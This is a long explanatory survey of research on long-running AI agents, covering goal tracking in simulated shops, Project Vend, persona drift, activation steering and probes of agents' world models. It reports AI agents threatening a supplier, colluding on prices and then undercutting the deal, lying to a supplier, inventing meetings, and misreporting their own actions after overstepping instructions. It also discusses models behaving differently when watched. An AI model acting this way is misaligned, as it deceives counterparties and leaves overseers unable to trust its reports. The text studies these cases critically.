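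Other agents never corrected their mistake but acted on it consistently. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent in *MerchantBench* believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was wrong because each product in the simulation has its own demand. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, which someone who saw only the nearly empty shop might mistake for a loss of interest in profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, too, was still trying to get money back when it threatened its supplier.

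The agents that gave up are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored repeated reminders to continue, either because its goal had changed or because it still believed its business no longer existed. The reminders didn't correct that belief, and an agent that holds it has no way to make a profit from the business. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could copy the conversation at that point, tell one copy that the goods are now in storage, and give the other only the usual reminder. If the first copy goes back to selling, the goal survived.

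By then, the agent's transcript was also full of its own messages about failure and crime. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that these messages could have kept the behaviour going, so a third copy should omit them.

In one *MerchantBench* run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, although it could still have taken useful steps. It then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure to stay consistent with the goal. That describes the behaviour fairly, but the agent's stated reason was a belief about the shop's prospects, not a loss of interest in money.

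Activity alone is a poor measure of whether an agent is still pursuing its goal. Shi and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that followed fixed rules and checked the shop every day. The program was active all year and earned about 24,500 yuan. Qwen3.7-Max had long quiet periods but earned more than twice as much on average.

Winding a business down can also serve the goal. The score in *CEO-Bench* was the cash in the bank on day 500, so it could make sense to stop spending on growth before the end. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, which may reflect that strategy rather than neglect.

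A program can score highly without keeping track of a goal. In *CEO-Bench*, a program with fixed prices and a few spending rules made $15.8 million, more than any language model. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying many combinations. A high-earning agent can also be careless. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models through five simulated years each. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by far, turning 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

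To measure recovery directly, researchers would need to mark each slip in the transcript, record how long the agent took to act on correct information again, and separate recoveries the agent began itself from those the simulation forced on it. For example, the passage of time in the simulation corrected Qwen's false end date, but an agent might never be reminded of a debt it forgot.

### Broken agreements that paid

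The mistakes so far mostly lost the agents money. In a competitive version of the vending test, breaking commitments helped the agent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

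The three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

Sol's pricing fits the strategic reading much better than forgetting. Sol broke the agreement by the smallest possible amount, in the direction that would win customers. It did so straight away, which makes forgetting unlikely. The price alone wouldn't rule out forgetting, because an agent that had forgotten the agreement but could see its rivals charging $2.15 might also choose $2.14. An agent with no stable goal would have had no reason to propose the agreement first, though it could have produced the same price by chance.

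According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. The agent had a reason to make this claim, since a supplier who believes it may cut its own price. Someone who compared the agent's emails with its records would find a contradiction and might count it as a tracking error.

One difficulty is that the models may know they are in a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and quotes it rejecting a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that treats the business as a game may break promises it would keep with real people. It may also behave better than usual if it suspects somebody is watching.

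### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods and customers, as *Project Vend* describes. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The model also had tools for keeping notes.

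The shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting a staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The plan may have dropped out of the agent's context, or it may still have been there and the agent gave in to customers anyway. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the plan was still in the agent's notes when it resumed the discounts, which Anthropic doesn't report.

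Memory failures can't explain all of the agent's poor decisions. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would bear the request in mind. This is evidence that profit had little influence on its decisions, but it wasn't a state-tracking slip, because the agent had all the relevant facts in front of it and broke no earlier commitment. Someone looking only for contradictions would miss it.

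On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

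Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, where the security team said that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. The agent gave staff this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. Anyone who read only its notes would have blamed a prank and stopped looking for the cause.

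Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. The instructions called the agent "the owner of a vending machine" and gave it a name and a home office, which could have encouraged it to play a human role. But they also stated the fact it got wrong, that it was a digital agent. It kept trying to run the shop throughout, at least in the sense that it argued about restocking and promised deliveries. Its account of itself therefore changed more than its goal visibly did. Controlled studies that measure persona can separate the two more carefully.

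### Later deployments

After the first phase, Andon Labs gave the shopkeeper better tools, and Anthropic said these had made it more reliable. By August 2025, seven real machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the account of the second phase, attributes part of the first shop's losses to employees who goaded the agent into selling metal cubes far below cost. A newspaper also tried the system in its offices, with one agent running a kiosk and another acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

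Problems also occur in deployments unrelated to shops. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions and that one had then given a false account of what it had done. OpenAI said that "benign" over-persistence might be the explanation.

### What case reports can't show

A report about a single deployment has no control run. Nobody repeated the shop's last days of March with different instructions, or without the employee who questioned the story about Sarah, so we can't tell whether the employee's correction made things worse or the date helped the agent recover. If the operator had saved the agent's full state and its notes, researchers could restart the agent from the afternoon of 31 March, change one thing at a time and see how often it claims to be human.

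Reports also tend to describe the most unusual cases. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of such an episode, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have it. People will write about that agent, not the other 999. Estimating how often these episodes happen requires knowing how many agents ran and for how long, including the uneventful weeks.

The customers can be unusual too. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to get the shopkeeper to misbehave, and they knew more about its weaknesses than most shops' customers would. The reports are therefore useful for finding possible failures but much less useful for predicting how an agent would behave in an ordinary shop.

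The organisations involved write their own accounts. Anthropic built the model that ran its shop, and Andon Labs helped to run the project. Both published embarrassing details, which counts in their favour, but they also chose which messages to quote and which explanations to offer. OpenAI likewise chose its explanation when it suggested over-persistence. That would mean the agent kept its goal and pushed too hard, which doesn't by itself explain why it gave a false account afterwards. An outsider would need the transcript to judge whether the agent had lost track of its actions or was hiding them. Chen and colleagues released the full record of every run in *CEO-Bench*, so other researchers can at least check the paper's interpretation of what the agents did.

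## Changes of persona in long conversations

The office shopkeeper's claim to be a person is an example of persona drift, in which a model's manner, self-description or character moves away from its starting role. That role may be one a user assigns, such as a vampire or a tutor, or the default helpful assistant that developers train the model to be.

### How researchers measure persona drift

One method is to ask the same probe question at several points in a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the latest message with a probe question, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations,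 Llama 2 drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds and gradually took on its partner's.

Li and colleagues proposed "attention decay" as the cause. When a language model chooses its next word, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the earlier text. In a small Llama model, the share of attention on the instruction stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. The chatbot became more stable when the researchers raised that share, which supports the hypothesis. However, these models are long superseded, and newer results fit the hypothesis less well.

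A program can easily check for French, but not for a personality. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *a* is the vector for the first answer and *b* the vector for the answer at turn *t*, then

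drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Vectors that point the same way give a drift of 0, and vectors at right angles give 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

This formula is a poor guide to goals. It will measure some drift when an agent restates the same motive in new words, but may measure very little between "I want to pay the supplier" and "I don't want to pay the supplier" because both are about the same thing. Some of the drift came from how the program presented the conversation. When Luo and Laban labelled each earlier message as the agent's own or its partner's, drift fell for all three models they tested, which suggests that the agents had partly lost track of who had said what.

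Researchers also use other language models to rate how well a reply fits a character. But any method based on probe questions can miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models stayed in character when asked about themselves, while the persona faded from their spontaneous behaviour.

### The Assistant Axis

A fourth method uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used them to measure how close Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each were to their default assistant persona.

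They began with 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role they wrote five prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers in which the model wasn't playing the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for the model's answers as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

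axis = average for the default assistant − average over the fully played roles

A reply's position is how far its activations extend along this direction. Any two averages define such a direction, so it matters that a separate analysis found nearly the same one. In all three models, the role vectors varied most along a direction close to this axis, with roles like evaluator and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other.

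Changing the activations also changed the persona. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic for each pair of models. The tested models, which had no special instructions, stayed in the assistant's range when helping with coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience tended to cause drift, while practical questions kept the model near the assistant end.

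The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, which doesn't look much like an agent gradually forgetting its role. Qwen began one conversation playing a broker of inside information and returned to the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

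Distance from the assistant also predicted harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character mattered too, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

The researchers then held the activations within a range, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation vector, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest allowed position, the capped activation is

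*h* + *v* × max(τ − *h* · *v*, 0)

If τ is 5, capping moves a reply at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many combinations on these tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

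These were mid-sized models without reasoning, and the users were simulated. Capping shows that position on the axis affects behaviour, but the axis may represent more than persona, because a direction that separates assistants from demons could also separate caution from recklessness.

### Drift in real coding sessions

The finding that coding causes little drift seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, in which Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people using coding agents. At several points in each session, they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

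A model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite language after a long session. In one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured models that were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions.

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, and 169 compactions made almost no difference on average. Neither attention decay, which should make drift grow with the transcript, nor the loss of a particular fact explains these results well.

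The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed about whether scores rose or fell. The effect also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 showed almost no drop.

Little of this suggests a new goal. An agent that admits to liking Python can still be trying to fix the same bug. Ding and colleagues had three models continue a coding task. The models' next tool call was more accurate when the transcript contained a real session from that task than when it contained a session from an unrelated task, probably because the real session included the relevant files and errors. Some older models, however, became wordier and ignored an instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

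### Attractor states in conversations between models

When no person steers a conversation between models, it may settle into an attractor state, a pattern that conversations tend to reach whatever their topic. In 2025, Anthropic reported that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. It called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

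Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns in debates. In each debate, two agents spent 20 turns arguing for and against one of 20 controversial statements. The agents ran on the same model in some debates and on two of seven different models in others. The researchers used text embeddings to compare the final replies.

They conclude that each model has its own attractor, partly because every model scored above 1 on a measure of separation. That score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so the score is always above 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Half of the eight models in this comparison scored below 2. Better evidence is that repeated debates ended similarly and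 that models differed in their habits. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did.

For mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping calculated how much closer the two models ended up than when each debated itself:

contraction = 1 − (distance between the mixed pair's final replies / distance between their final replies in self-debates)

The models in the 17 pairs moved 23.6% closer together on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved 1.3% further apart. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way.

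The debates also gave each agent a position to defend, which is a simple kind of goal. After each turn, the researchers asked the agents how far they supported the statement. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral from either side. The replies of Grok agents arguing for and against became similar in the embeddings, but their stated positions stayed far apart.

### When to remind a model of its persona

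Leins and colleagues tested whether the timing of reminders matters. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the student's symptoms were fading from the conversation.

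Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, a reminder came only when the score had moved a set distance from its starting value. The reminder was either a short instruction to remember the persona or the full persona description. In another condition, a second model wrote a correction specific to the symptoms that had faded or become too strong.

| Reminder | Timing | Average score, start to end | Reduction in rate of decline |
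|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | When drift appeared | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When drift appeared | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appeared | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift to appear before correcting it had no clear overall advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule. The specific corrections worked much better, but the comparison favours them because the model that wrote them received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could target those symptoms directly.

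The persona description was in the model's instructions throughout, so missing text can't explain the drift. Improvement after a reminder doesn't show that the model had forgotten anything.

### Does a new persona bring a new goal?

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, and requires its values to be consistent but allows its style to vary. By this definition, a model that becomes chattier but keeps its values still has the same persona, so the coding sessions may contain no persona drift. Most of the measures above also count changes of style, so they don't show whether the goal changed.

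*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a goal such as making a profit belongs to the Assistant rather than the model, much as a character's ambitions in a novel aren't the author's. A model that slips into another character would then pursue that character's goals. Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account of 20 Questions concerns secrets, and this view extends it to goals.

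Marks and colleagues support this with cases in which narrow training changes a model's whole character. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also say that they want to harm people, possibly because someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious character.

The opposing view is that training also instills tendencies in the underlying model, which persist whichever character it plays. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe several versions. In the most extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In a milder one, the model learns a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even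 if none of the characters had the goal of engaging users.

Some evidence suggests that models have tendencies of this kind. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the model would calculate dice odds, and if it landed tails, the model would plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training chose almost evenly. The Assistant's preferences influenced the text even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. This could reflect a tendency below the persona, or the Assistant's character may have carried over into the user's lines. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the question.

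*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what six models did as characters in 40 stories with what they did at the same points without the persona. The characters remained recognisable throughout. But in about three-quarters of the choices, the model's default action was already acceptable for the character, and where the model and the character differed, the model was more cautious than the character should have been. A shop agent told to play a ruthless manager might therefore use ruthless language while still paying its bills.

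Evidence from inside the models supports a mixture of the two views. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices as the Assistant. When they told the model to be evil, its preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the same direction still weakly predicted them (0.24). Pushing activations along that direction changed the choices of all six personas tested. The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery that produces preferences, even though their preferences differ. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences behind all the personas.

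The third possibility is simply that only the style changed. The three accounts make different predictions about an agent whose persona has drifted:

| Account | Task performance | Refusals | Unfinished commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals belong to the character | Changes to suit the new character | Change to suit the new character | Kept only if the new character would keep them |
| Training fixes tendencies below the persona | Shows the same leanings under every character | Stay much the same | Kept about as often as before, even by a character who wouldn't |
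| Only style changed | Stays the same apart from tone and format | Same decisions in different words | Kept as before, with differently worded emails |

The results on refusals fit the first account best. In Lu and colleagues' tests, prompts that assigned a harmful role raised the rate of harmful answers from below 5% to between 65 and 89%. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. As the characters faded, the models behaved more like versions with no assigned persona and refused more unsafe requests. The second account could explain this as a return of the models' trained tendencies, but the first can explain it too, because it treats the default assistant as another character.

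The results for task performance are less clear. When the conversations were interviews with the character, answers to general instructions improved towards the level of models without a persona. When users asked for a series of unrelated tasks, quality rose and later fell, but it also fell for models without a persona, so drift away from the character isn't a good explanation for the decline.

No published study seems to track an agent's persona and its pursuit of an assigned goal separately through the same run. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It studied pairs of agents that mostly negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had a role and a private description of what counted as a good outcome. In 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal, one agent began to act like its partner. In one case, a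 customer's agent started to write like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

The customer wanted a good deal, not just any deal, so the fact that about 93% of the conversations ended in one doesn't show that the agents kept their goals. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for role changes only in completed deals, so they couldn't tell whether such changes made negotiations more likely to fail. Their judge also counted decisions that suited the partner as a change of role, which mixes persona with goal. A better analysis would judge the role from the agent's language alone, then check whether agents that changed roles got worse deals.

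None of these studies tests whether an agent keeps its earlier promises after its persona drifts. The owner of the coffee shop could test this by copying the episode on Thursday, with Monday's promise to the supplier still in the transcript. In one copy, a lonely customer confides in the agent at length, and in the other, a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. If the first agent starts to write like a devoted friend but both agents pay on Friday, probably only its style changed. If the first agent pays less often, the long conversation may only have distracted it. To check, the owner could give two more copies equally long conversations, with one playing a scrupulous bookkeeper and the other a charming swindler. If the bookkeeper pays and the swindler doesn't, the agent's commitment to paying depends on its character.

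## Reading the agent's beliefs from its internal activations

When the shop agent wrongly tells its supplier that the shop owes nothing, it may have lost track of the debt or it may be lying. Behaviour alone often isn't enough to determine what an agent believes or wants, and the agent can use the same words in both cases, but its activations might differ. Researchers used activations to build the Assistant Axis, and similar methods can look for beliefs. If the agent's activations represented the bill as unpaid while it denied the debt, lost information would be a poor explanation for the denial.

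### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information out of a model's activations. To build one for the coffee bill, the operator would run many episodes, save the activations just before each of the agent's replies, and label each set "paid" or "unpaid" from the bank records. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

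P(unpaid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. A non-linear probe is a small neural network that can find more complicated patterns.

The operator then tests the probe on episodes held out of training. High accuracy there isn't enough to show that the probe reads the agent's belief, because it may rely on something else that correlates with the labels. If most of the unpaid bills come from early in the week, the probe may only have learned to recognise a short transcript. The operator can check for this by measuring how well transcript length alone predicts the labels. Another check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels, which should fail on the held-out episodes.

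A powerful probe can also work out something that the model never did. Given the activations for both a promise and a later payment, it could calculate the balance itself. For this reason, *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), which decodes the state of a story after every sentence, separates what a decoder can read at a single point from what it infers by combining several sentences.

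Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. A matching change is strong evidence that the model uses the information, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

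### A game board inside a language model

Much of this work goes back to a study of the board game Othello, in which each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. A non-linear probe could still read the position of the discs from the model's activations with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match, at least in some situations.

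Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with player and opponent labels worked, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations was enough to control the model's moves.

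A failed probe may mean the researchers looked for the wrong thing. A probe for "the shop owes $400" could fail on an agent that represents this debt as "the supplier is waiting for money".

### Good moves from an incoherent map

A model can also perform well without a coherent picture of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two Othello models released by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. They replaced some of each model's predicted moves with other legal moves. The model trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, presumably because the replacements led to positions that strong players rarely reach.

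Other experiments used models trained on routes through a street map. If two routes end at the same corner, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations from both. On one version of this test, a model trained on random routes scored 100% when the continuations were one step long, but only 50% when they were longer.

An agent with an incoherent model of its environment may make no visible errors until something unusual happens. In the simulated vending business, many breakdowns began when a delivery came later in the day than the agent had assumed. This kind of error differs from forgetting because restoring lost text to the transcript wouldn't correct the agent's model of how deliveries work.

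### What a competent agent must have learned

A capable agent can be only so wrong about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof considers goals of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one situation and then another. It assumes that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best possible chance.

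Let *P* be the true probability that some action in some situation has a particular result. By giving the agent different goals and watching its choices, an observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a supplier delivers late. The observer tells the agent that its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes for the next 50 orders, either at most *k* late deliveries or more than *k*, and that it succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* is about 10, it is acting as if 20% of deliveries come late.

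For an event with probability *P* = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51 gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the truth. With *n* = 501, the margin is 0.03. The result is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and *n* is 51, the margin is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform perfectly on goals it must achieve with its next action without learning anything about these probabilities. This fits the results of Vafa and colleagues, since predicting a legal next move is close to such a goal.

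If an agent reliably completes long and varied tasks, its slips probably don't come from ignorance of the usual effects of its actions. They may still come from ignorance of rare events, such as a supplier sending the wrong goods. A few failures also don't show that an agent lacks a world model. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the world models researchers extracted from their choices had low average error.

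Erratic choices don't show it either. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half.

However, the original theorem is about how the world works, and it assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step. A promise made on Monday would be part of that state, so the agent would never have to remember it. Cifuentes extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, but knowing how suppliers behave is still different from remembering what one of them is owed. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent consults its world model when it acts.

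### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour. They put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in simulated grids that ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from no inner walls to a full maze. At each step, the model read a text version of the whole grid, reasoned briefly and moved one cell. They told it to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible, so they counted a move as right if it lay on a shortest route.

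The agent's share of correct moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. That consistency suggests the agent was responding to the task and not to quirks of particular layouts.

When a locked door blocked the route, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

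But the agent made about 97% of its moves correctly in these grids, so the wrong moves towards the key were only around 2% of all moves. Some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance, because in open space two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to any given cell. Better evidence comes from grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent unaffected by keys should do so about half the time.

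Forgetting can't explain this, because the prompt showed the whole grid at every step. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a weak tendency to seek keys that competed with its assigned goal, much as some coding agents' concern for security competed with their instructions.

### Decoding the agent's map

The main probe took the coordinates of one cell and the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. It predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

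The maps were blurred. The probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, and it often missed walls. But even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

The researchers then checked the agent's moves against its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of all moves were right on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers call the second figure the recovery rate, and conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

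In this invented example, A is the agent, G is the goal and dots are open cells:

```
Real grid        Decoded map
. . . . .        . . . G .
A . . G .        A . . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

On the real grid, the goal is three steps to the right. Moving up leaves the agent four steps away, so the move is wrong. On the decoded map, the goal is one row higher and four steps away, so moving up is part of a shortest route. The move therefore counts as recovered, and the agent appears to have pursued the right goal with a wrong belief about where it was.

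### Do the maps explain the mistakes?

The same example shows how a move can be recovered by luck. Moving right is also correct on the decoded map, so two of the four moves count as correct. Suppose the agent's wrong moves were random (up, down or left) and the probe was equally likely to place the goal one row too high or too low. A third of the wrong moves would then count as recovered, or half if the agent never moved directly away from the goal. These figures make the 57.9% average less impressive, though the appropriate baseline depends on the walls. The researchers could find this baseline by scoring each wrong move on maps with equally large errors in random directions.

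An appendix gives the opposite comparison. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real grid in 7 × 7 grids, and 61.1% in 15 × 15 grids. These percentages and the recovery rates are shares of different totals, so both are easier to compare as shares of all moves. On 7 × 7 grids, 9.9% of moves were wrong on the decoded map, so about 8.6% of all moves were wrong on the decoded map but right on the real grid. Only 2.7% were wrong on the real grid, and the recovery rate was 48.3%, so about 1.3% of all moves were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map.

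| Grid size | Moves right only on the real grid | Moves right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

Some of the agent's moves were right on either the real grid or the decoded map, but not both. In the small grids, most of these moves were right on the real grid. In the large ones, the split was about even. Overall, 86.9% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, the second figure should have been higher. It was higher in only one of the six wall-density groups, by 90.0% to 88.9%.

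Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal loses too much information. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the agent's moves better than the real grid did. But with more candidates, more moves count as correct, so a better fit was likely regardless of what the agent believed.

The decoded map may also show an early belief that the agent had corrected by the time it moved. The probe read the activations before the model reasoned, and the model could look at the grid again while reasoning. After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe became better at predicting the agent's next move (from 41.5% to 66.5%).

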